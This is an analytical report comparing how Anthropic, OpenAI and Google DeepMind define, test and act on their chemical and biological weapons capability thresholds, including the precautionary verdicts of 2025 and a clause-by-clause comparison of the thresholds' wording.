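# Whether ASL-3, OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the same capability

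## The three rating schemes and the verdicts of 2025

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions it will take once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one in force in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while OpenAI set them for help with chemical and biological weapons. That year, each company announced that a new model might be able to give such help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3" in May, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in July, and in August Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a "critical capability level".

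These labels do not all refer to the same kind of thing, so this section uses three terms to distinguish them. A *capability threshold* is a written description of the abilities that would require a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards. A *safeguard standard* is a set of protective measures, such as filters that block dangerous answers or controls on the computers that hold the model. A *verdict* is the developer's published statement that a model has reached, may have reached, or has not reached a capability threshold.

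ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is a safeguard standard. The weapons-related capability threshold that led to its use in 2025 was CBRN-3, roughly the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training. High is the lower of two capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework; the upper one is Critical. A critical capability level, or CCL, is also a capability threshold, but Google DeepMind sets a lower *alert threshold* on its tests to show when a model may soon reach the CCL.

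The label "ASL-3" describes how Anthropic guards a model and leaves open what the model can do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having found that it met the CBRN-3 capability threshold. ASL-3 also applies to more than weapons risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the ASL-3 protections against theft for any model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

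The weapons thresholds of all three companies depend on *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Uplift can only be measured against a *baseline*, meaning the tools the person would have without the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so it doesn't count chatbots released since then as tools a would-be attacker already has.

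### From test to decision

Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it examined in full. A model qualifies if its gain on automated tests is equivalent to at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that converts better performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques is also enough on its own. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can also order a full assessment at their discretion.

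In the full assessment, Anthropic tries to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, even after outsiders have improved it with widely accessible methods. Staff map how an attacker might use the model, test it for the skills involved, and forecast how its scores will change before the next round. They must also assume that someone will steal the model or find a jailbreak (a prompting trick that gets round its refusals), so they test versions without the usual safety training. A version trained not to refuse is called a *helpful-only model*, and all three companies need something like it because testers could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability.

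The results go into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and before going ahead they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

To *rule out* a threshold is to show that a model is below it, and to *rule in* is to show that the model is above it. When Anthropic can do neither for CBRN-3, it acts as though the model had crossed the threshold, unless it can make the case that the model is safely below. A footnote in the policy allows for a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule it out to its own satisfaction. A model under ASL-3 might therefore be well past CBRN-3, or some distance short of it and hard to test.

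OpenAI's process starts with what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI runs these tests before release on every model or product within the framework's scope, which includes new frontier models, agents that extend what AI systems can do, and existing models whose conditions of use change substantially, for instance through new features. Because OpenAI judges each release, a product such as ChatGPT agent, which combines a model with a browser and other tools, could get its own verdict.

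Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning probing by human experts, laboratory studies, or assessment by outside evaluators. The scores alone do not determine the conclusion, which OpenAI describes as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

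OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions and may act without the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule that a threshold counts as crossed if the company tries and fails to rule out a crossing, although OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a crossing looks likely.

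Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) centres on an alert threshold. The company regularly runs "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models, and it sets the threshold so that an alert comes if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. An alert therefore does not establish that the model has the capability. Whether one comes depends partly on the speed of progress, and if progress quickens, the company can lower the threshold or test more often.

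After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan then goes for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", of which Google DeepMind gives three examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. At the other two companies the chief executive is responsible for the decision, but Google DeepMind names no individual officer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), available by November 2025, also describes how the company handles uncertain results. The company keeps a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests. If it cannot show that a model is below the CCL, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies the matching mitigations, which in practice is close to Anthropic's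 rule.

All three developers consult outsiders, and none of them needs an outsider's agreement to reach a verdict.

### What a verdict sets in motion

For CBRN-3, Anthropic has to meet both halves of the ASL-3 standard. The deployment half, which concerns misuse by customers, requires that testers playing attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic must also be able to find and fix breaches quickly. For Claude Opus 4, it met these requirements mainly with classifiers, separate AI models that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of content. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

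The security half of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can strip out the safeguards. The standard has to hold against criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable means. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard slightly to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch.

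A High verdict in biology and chemistry likewise requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, as well as stronger security. OpenAI can justify its misuse safeguards by arguing that users cannot get the capability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For security, the framework lists layered defences, strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It does not specify which kinds of thief these must stop, so it is hard to tell whether High security is stronger or weaker than ASL-3 security.

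OpenAI can also change its safeguards without changing the threshold. If another developer releases a High model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it does so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it remains more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind requires a "safety case" for a model that reaches a CCL for misuse. This is a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate to the risk, and a governance body must accept it before general release. For protection against theft, the company uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that runs from SL1 to SL5. It recommends SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic attackers, for its first CBRN level. That is roughly what Anthropic requires at ASL-2, its ordinary baseline. Google DeepMind reasons that the low-resourced actors described in the threshold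 might do great harm with stolen weights but are unlikely to be able to steal them. It presents SL2 as a recommended minimum for the whole field and says its own security may often exceed it.

Anthropic wants protection against organised crime for a capability that Google DeepMind would guard at a lower level, even though both thresholds concern help to people with modest resources. This disagreement about which thieves to guard against has no bearing on what the companies' models can do, so the required level of security is a poor guide to a model's capability.

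The companies also differ in how firmly they bind themselves when safeguards are not ready. Anthropic would first look for interim measures that give equal assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model or, if the missing safeguards were for security, delete the weights. OpenAI commits to not releasing a High model until the safeguards suffice, and to halting further development at the Critical level until it has worked out what standard would apply. Google DeepMind writes that a response plan "may involve" pausing release or development.

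### The verdicts of 2025

The table gives each developer's verdict on weapons for models of about the same generation. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is that of the May update to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

| Date | Model | Verdict on weapons | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | Below CBRN-3 | ASL-2 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Below High | High safeguards not required |
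| 9 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the CBRN alert threshold | CCL safeguards not required |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May have reached CBRN-3 | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Below CBRN-3 | ASL-2 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | May have reached High | High safeguards, as a precaution |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Above the alert threshold; may have reached the CCL (later revised to "not reached") | CBRN mitigations |
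| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version (OpenAI) | May have reached High | High safeguards, as a precaution |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the CCL and the alert threshold | CBRN mitigations kept as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Treated as having reached CBRN-3 | ASL-3 |

Each company's first warning was a *precautionary verdict*, meaning that the developer applied safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, without finding that it had. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 and might go back to ASL-2, but it ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) likewise said that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause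 severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the same reason for the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, the model that handles harder problems, but did not apply the verdict to the whole GPT-5 family.

When these announcements came out, each of the three developers was no longer confident that its model was below its threshold, but none had shown that its model had reached the threshold. The point at which a developer loses that confidence depends on its tests and its caution as well as on the model.

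Only Google DeepMind later settled its open case, concluding after further analysis that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below even the alert threshold for CBRN, but by that time the company had adopted a third version of its framework, which redefined the CCL, so the two verdicts use different thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the alert threshold for CBRN, but it had for cybersecurity, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

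## Three views on whether the verdicts are equivalent

The three precautionary verdicts of 2025 can be read in at least three ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have set the same threshold in different words, and their models may have reached it at about the same time. The thresholds may only sound alike. Or the verdicts may not establish where the models stand, because each company announced only that it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. Most of the published argument is about the thresholds, so applying it to the verdicts requires a further inference.

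### One line in different words

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its *Issue Brief* on 12 May 2025, shortly before the first of the three verdicts. The brief compares the biological-weapon thresholds of six member companies, including the three AI developers discussed here, and describes most of the thresholds as "slight variations on the same core" threshold. A model crosses that core threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift". After discussions with academics, companies and government participants, it judged that a consensus was emerging.

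The frameworks are alike partly because Anthropic published the first one, in 2023, and others drew on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, covers twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and lists help with biological weapons among the most common threats. METR also warned that some of the policies differ substantially, but its examples came from NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI and Magic, not from the three companies compared here.

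The thresholds may also not need to match exactly. The Frontier Model Forum wanted developers to use the shared threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, because someone with good instructions still needs a laboratory and materials. If a threshold only has to prompt precautions early enough, small differences between companies' thresholds matter little.

The timing of the verdicts is weak evidence that the three thresholds mark the same capability. All three verdicts came within about ten weeks, as one would expect if companies at a similar stage were approaching the same threshold. But when models improve quickly, they can also pass thresholds set some distance apart within weeks. Google DeepMind also concluded from its own analysis that its warning was a false alarm.

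A larger gap in the argument is that the Forum compared thresholds but not models. Two companies can agree on which capabilities would be dangerous and still disagree about whether a particular model has them.

### Similar words, different bars

Much of the case for the opposite reading comes from the same brief. Every threshold the Frontier Model Forum examined depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to decide for itself how much help meets that description. The Forum warned that this subjectivity may make it hard to compare companies reliably.

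It also left open which baseline developers should use, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose two companies get the same results from testing the same model. One compares the model with the tools of 2021, so it counts everything chatbots have added since then as uplift. The other uses today's tools as the baseline and counts only the model's advantage over existing chatbots. The first could find significant uplift and the second very little. Amazon and Meta use current tools, while OpenAI and Anthropic each chose a fixed year. The Forum saw a case for fixing the year, since otherwise models could become steadily more dangerous while the measured uplift stayed the same. But it doubted that a fixed year would work in the long term.

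Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different baselines, and they also differ over whom the model must help and how much harm must follow. Companies can also use the same label for different capabilities. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon, whereas OpenAI's High concerns novices and known threats.

The evidence behind the thresholds is hard to compare because so little of it is public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, assessed eight developers against the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for clear and measurable thresholds. It found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how it defined its thresholds or clearly mapped them to particular tests. Google DeepMind had attributed its levels to "ongoing analysis" without publishing the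 details. This lack of disclosure does not establish that the thresholds differ, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they are the same.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to CBRN-3 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, and planned to share the list with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. In a second footnote, it described the comparison with the resources of 2023 as hard to make in practice. The published sentence therefore gives only part of the threshold, so comparing it with OpenAI's sentence means comparing two summaries.

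Readers have ranked the levels differently even when working from the published wording. In an online discussion of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023), one participant called the company's thresholds very high. Another objected that for autonomy, a model's ability to act and do research by itself, High was well below what Anthropic required for ASL-3. A model could reach High by doing open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. To reach ASL-3, it had to completely automate an AI researcher's job or double the speed of AI progress. On that reading, ASL-3 was closer to Critical than to High.

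The first participant replied that the remark had been about other categories: cybersecurity, where even High seemed very demanding, and the Critical levels for CBRN weapons and persuasion. The participant had not meant it as a comparison with Anthropic, which had yet to define ASL-4. By then the two agreed on most points. Their exchange suggests that the order of the scales can differ by domain, so High may be below ASL-3 for autonomy but not for weapons. Neither compared the thresholds for helping novices make biological weapons.

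### What the tests could not exclude

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic thought the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", and it preferred to err on the side of caution in unclear cases.

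On this view, the verdict describes the state of Anthropic's evidence, and outsiders learn much less from it about the model. For example, the threshold might be 100 on an imaginary capability scale. One developer's tests show only that its model is between 50 and 110, while a second developer's tests show that its model is between 95 and 140. Neither can rule out the threshold, so both issue a precautionary verdict, although the first model may be only half as capable as the second. A third developer with more precise tests finds that its model is between 80 and 90 and rules the threshold out, even though that model could be more capable than the first. This can all happen with a single shared threshold, and the real developers may have set different ones.

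A verdict's consequences for the developer may also influence it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic later argued its own policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A developer whose safeguards are ready can declare a threshold reached as a precaution sooner than one that would have to delay a release.

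A precautionary verdict still gives some information about a model. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, which puts an upper limit on its estimate of Claude Opus 4's capability. Anthropic had also run trials in which novices worked on weapons-related tasks and biosecurity experts graded the results. According to Kaplan, performance with Claude Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. A company that can no longer rule out a threshold it had ruled out for every previous model has usually learned something about the new one. But the verdict doesn't set a lower limit, so nobody can infer from two such verdicts that the models are equally capable.

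OpenAI's first framework was closer to a scale, rating models Low, Medium, High or Critical. METR notes that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models Medium for biological risk. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels, saying they played no part in how it did its preparedness work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that they had still been useful because they let readers place different models on a scale from 0 to 4. Now every model that OpenAI judges below High has the same rating, however close it is to that level.

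Precautionary verdicts have remained in use since 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### How a rival's model can change a developer's safeguards

All three developers have rules under which a rival's release can affect their own precautions, so it matters in practice whether the verdicts are equivalent.

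Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released a High or Critical model with weaker protections, it must "rigorously confirm" the release. It must also share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival. Rivals' models can also affect ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a product's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that "have crossed the capability thresholds" and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

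Both rules use OpenAI's own thresholds, so OpenAI has to judge where the rival's model falls on OpenAI's scale, and the framework has no procedure for doing so. If all the developers share one threshold, a rival's announcement that its model has crossed it would provide most of the evidence OpenAI needs. If their thresholds differ, OpenAI would need to run its own tests on a helpful-only version of the model, which a company cannot normally obtain from a competitor that keeps its weights private. And if the rival has issued only a precautionary verdict, it has not established that its model crossed a threshold at all. For example, Anthropic's failure to rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Opus 4 did not establish that the model was High.

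OpenAI would also have to compare the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Without that, it is hard to say what "more protective" means.

Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its 2025 policy. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of AI risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund trace the clause to the policy's first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen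 its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic previously promised strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals did less. Since February 2026, it has promised a more modest set whatever rivals do, with additions under certain conditions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the modest set includes the ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. Most of the conditional promises concern models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Under a broader one, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a much better safeguard adopted by a competitor if it can do so at similar cost. To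 keep that promise, Anthropic has to compare safeguards but doesn't have to rank the competitor's model. Even so, it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

Google DeepMind has relied on such comparisons since early 2025. The February version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It also let the company adjust the recommended security level for a model that was not meaningfully different from widely available models with no demonstrated link to severe harm. The September version dropped the condition on adoption but added a comparison with competitors. Google DeepMind can now argue that a model is safe to release partly by considering whether another company's publicly deployed model "is at the same CCL" with less effective safeguards.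 If so, Google DeepMind's own release is less likely to add much risk.

That is the most explicit of the three clauses, since it rates a competitor's model on Google DeepMind's scale. It is also easier to use than OpenAI's, which applies only after rigorous confirmation and a public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind treats the comparison as one of several factors in an overall judgment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still applies this reasoning to models that are "similarly capable and have few mitigations".

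### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points, and someone could side with a different view on each.

If the thresholds' wording differs enough, a single model could cross one and fall short of another. The Forum calls the differences "slight," which implies that this would be rare, but it did not test that on any model.

Companies that agree on the wording may still require different evidence. One might act on automated scores while another waits for trials with people. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* listed as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum's May brief recommended combining several kinds of test, but still could not specify which combination would be enough.

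Whether the companies' thresholds match doesn't determine whether their models are equally capable. Only results from the same tests, run on all the models under similar conditions, could show whether they are.

Any claim that ASL-3 matches High should give a date, because a verdict applies to one version of a threshold and the companies revise their policies. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, some with only minor changes. In April 2026 Google introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below its critical levels and include one for CBRN weapons. OpenAI has changed less. In May 2026 it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

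Finally, the three scales cover different domains. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had formal thresholds for cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic had only committed to keep assessing the risk. Only Google DeepMind had a formal threshold for harmful manipulation. The scales as a whole therefore could not be equivalent, even if the three biological thresholds turn out to be.

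## What the biological-weapon thresholds say, clause by clause

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the companies' thresholds as slight variations on a common core. The brief prints them side by side but does not explain the effect of each variation. Some clauses lower a threshold, so that a less capable model would reach it, and others raise it.

The table gives the wording in force in mid-2025. "STEM" stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and "dual-use" describes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. The baseline in the last column comes from a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

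| | CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | High (OpenAI) | CBRN Uplift Level 1 (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Someone with a "basic STEM" background, funding and up to a year | A "novice" with a "basic relevant technical background" | A "low-resourced actor" |
| Degree of help | "Significantly assist" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" the act | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase in ability" |
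| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No use of generative AI |
| Act | "Obtaining, producing, or deploying"; elsewhere "create/obtain and deploy" | "Create" | Carrying out "dual-use scientific protocols" that serve an attack |
| Outcome | A CBRN weapon | A known biological or chemical threat | A "mass casualty event" |

Google DeepMind (2025) and Anthropic later revised their frameworks, so the comparison applies only to the verdicts of spring and summer 2025.

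### The person the model helps

Anthropic and OpenAI both define the person being helped by education. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example, which a mechanical engineer would have. OpenAI's novice needs a *relevant* background, which probably excludes the engineer but includes a biology student. A biology student can do more with the same advice, so a less capable model might be enough to get OpenAI's novice to a working result, which would make High slightly easier to reach than ASL-3.

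Google DeepMind describes the person by resources, so a biologist with a doctorate and no money could count as low-resourced. The questions it put to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also ranged from ones a non-expert might ask to ones that mostly only a very experienced PhD could ask. The person in its threshold may therefore be more skilled but poorer than the other two companies' novices.

The thresholds also differ in their assumptions about money and time. Anthropic assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year, whereas OpenAI specifies neither a budget nor a deadline. Funding helps an attacker with or without a model, but good advice is more useful to someone who can afford to act on it. On balance, Anthropic's assumption probably makes CBRN-3 easier to reach, and Google DeepMind's restriction to low-resourced actors makes its level harder to reach.

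More training raises people's success with a model, but it also raises the baseline, which is their success without one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people to write attack plans with or without a model. The team had to decide who counts as a non-expert. It turned away people with no relevant training, who could not have acted on a model's guidance, and people with a lot of training, who could have managed without a model.

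For biology, the team accepted people who had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a biology degree. This would have excluded a biology graduate, who fits Anthropic's example of someone with a basic technical background. The imaginary attacker in the biological scenario had $7,500, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assumption that the attacker has funding. Two teams could both say they were measuring help to novices while studying quite different people.

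### How much help

The verbs distinguish the thresholds better than the adjectives "significant", "meaningful" and "substantial", which do not put them in any order. Under OpenAI's wording, the model "enables" novices to create a threat, which suggests that they must end up able to do it. Anthropic requires only significant help, and Google DeepMind requires only a substantial increase in ability. Someone whose chance of success rises from almost nothing to 5% has had a large increase but is still very likely to fail. On a strict reading, High is therefore the hardest of the three to reach on this point.

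The strict reading may be too strict. OpenAI describes the danger behind the threshold as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terror events, which does not require any particular novice to succeed.

None of the three companies specifies how often an assisted attempt has to work, so a model that would help one novice in fifty succeed could count as above or below their thresholds. Amazon does include such a condition, requiring that a non-expert be able to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon.

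### Three baselines

OpenAI's baseline predates modern chatbots, and Google DeepMind's excludes them by definition. Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes early ones such as ChatGPT if chatbots count as "online resources", which the policy leaves unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 refers more broadly to "tools available in 2023". But the comparison group in the trial it describes had only basic internet resources, so the baseline Anthropic used in practice may have been closer to Google DeepMind's than the wording suggests.

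Google DeepMind's baseline has no date and covers everything a person can find without generative AI, including papers and laboratory guides published since 2021. As that material grows, Google DeepMind's baseline rises while OpenAI's stays at 2021. OpenAI's baseline is therefore probably the weakest of the three, which makes High easier to reach in this respect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 24% of novices complete a test task when they use a certain model. With the tools of 2021, 6% would complete it, and with the tools of 2023, 10% would. Uplift is the assisted success rate divided by the baseline:

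- on the 2021 baseline, 24 ÷ 6 = 4-fold uplift;
- on the 2023 baseline, 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4-fold uplift.

Suppose also that both developers use a cutoff of 2.8-fold, the figure below which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable in its trial of Claude Opus 4. The model is over the cutoff on the 2021 baseline and under it on the 2023 baseline, although its capability is the same.

In this example, the assisted success rate must be above 16.8% (2.8 × 6%) to exceed 2.8-fold uplift on the earlier baseline, and above 28% (2.8 × 10%) on the later one. A model with a rate between 16.8% and 28% would therefore exceed the threshold only on the earlier baseline.

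Much of that gap comes from dividing by the baseline. Gupta and colleagues subtract the baseline instead, and call an improvement material only if it is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, or ten points on a percentage scale. In the example, the model is 18 points above the 2021 baseline and 14 points above the 2023 baseline, so it passes the ten-point test on both. Only models scoring between 16% and 20% would pass against the 2021 baseline and fail against the 2023 one. Division multiplies the four-point difference between the baselines by 2.8, while subtraction leaves it at four points. None of the three thresholds specifies which method to use.

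The baselines may differ less in practice than in the written policies. Nobody in 2025 could give a comparison group the internet of 2021. The obvious substitute is today's internet without chatbots, and a company that used it would be close to Google DeepMind's baseline, whatever year its own policy named. Similarly, Amazon's threshold compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, but Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet through an ordinary search engine.

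### Making a weapon and using it

Anthropic published two versions of CBRN-3 in the same policy. In the main table, the model must be able to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. In the appendix, it must help them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. The appendix version is easier for a model to meet because significant help with any one of these steps is enough, while the main table requires help with both getting a weapon and using it.

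Anthropic refers readers of the main table to the appendix for the full definition, so the version with "or" is more likely to be the actual threshold. Yet Anthropic used the version with "and" when it reported its tests of Claude Opus 4. In its report on activating ASL-3, it used both within a few pages, presumably because it saw no difference between them. As a result, other people's comparisons also use different versions. The Frontier Model Forum reproduces the one with "or", while Gupta and colleagues quote the one with "and".

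OpenAI's threshold covers only creating a weapon. Its tests include questions on five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, but a model could reach High without helping with release. High is therefore easier to reach than CBRN-3 if CBRN-3 requires help with creating or obtaining a weapon "and" with deploying it. If CBRN-3 requires help with only one of these ("or"), High is slightly harder to reach, because help with obtaining a finished weapon or deploying one would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

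Google DeepMind's threshold covers only help with scientific protocols, and that help counts only if it substantially increases a person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind defines the risk as covering an attack's development, preparation and execution. The person's ability to cause mass casualties also depends on steps where the model may be no use.

Google DeepMind's limit to scientific help could also change a result. Gupta and colleagues had separate panels grade each plan's technical side and its operational side, such as the chance that security forces would stop the plot. For chemical weapons, they found no technical uplift, but on the operational side, people who revised their earlier plans with the model's help came close to the cutoff for material uplift. Anthropic could count operational help under "deploying", whereas Google DeepMind's wording seems to exclude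 it.

How much a deployment clause raises a threshold again depends on whether a company divides the success rates or subtracts them. In the invented example with the 2021 baseline, if half of those who complete the weapon could also deploy it, with or without the model, success over the whole attack falls to 12% with the model and 3% without. Uplift is still 4-fold, so the clause would make little difference to a company that divides. But the gain shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, below the ten-point mark, which could reverse the result for a company that subtracts.

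### A weapon, a threat or a mass casualty event

Read literally, Google DeepMind's threshold describes the most severe outcome, a mass casualty event. A weapon that injured a few people could satisfy CBRN-3 or High but not Google DeepMind's threshold.

The surrounding documents narrow this difference. OpenAI designed its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic wrote that it focused mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. Google DeepMind gives no figure for a mass casualty event. Gupta and colleagues use a figure of 100 casualties, and if Google DeepMind's testers used a similar number, they could be testing for a less severe outcome than OpenAI's staff are.

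OpenAI's restriction to "known" threats matters little for novices, who are unlikely to invent a new one. The range of weapons matters more. CBRN-3 and Google DeepMind's level also include radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model could meet those two thresholds, as written, in more ways, whether or not the developer tests for each type of weapon.

A clause that describes a worse outcome can be easier to meet. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate two probabilities for each plan, that the attacker would succeed in releasing the weapon and that at least 100 casualties would follow. They based the threshold for each on historical rates. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 214 (about 55%) led to its use and 11 (about 3%) caused 100 or more casualties. The more pessimistic panel estimated both probabilities at 11% for the chemical plans written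 with the model's help, which was far below the threshold for release but well above the threshold for mass casualties. The team had set the casualty threshold very low because few past plots had caused that many casualties.

### Whether the differences add up or cancel

High and Google DeepMind's level are the easier pair to rank. Their baselines are fairly close, though OpenAI's is probably weaker. OpenAI requires only that a novice create a threat, and the novice may have money. Google DeepMind requires that someone with few resources become more able to cause mass casualties. Most of these differences make High the easier threshold to reach. The main exception is the word "enables", which raises OpenAI's threshold if read strictly. The ranking would also weaken if Google DeepMind's testers set a low number for mass casualties.

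Whether High or CBRN-3 is the lower threshold depends largely on whether Anthropic meant "and" or "or". If it meant "and", OpenAI's earlier baseline and its silence on deployment both make High easier to reach. If it meant "or", CBRN-3 covers more kinds of help than High, which at least partly cancels the effect of the baseline. Anthropic's assumptions about funding and time have a similar effect. No one has measured the size of these effects, so the wording is not enough to determine which threshold is lower.

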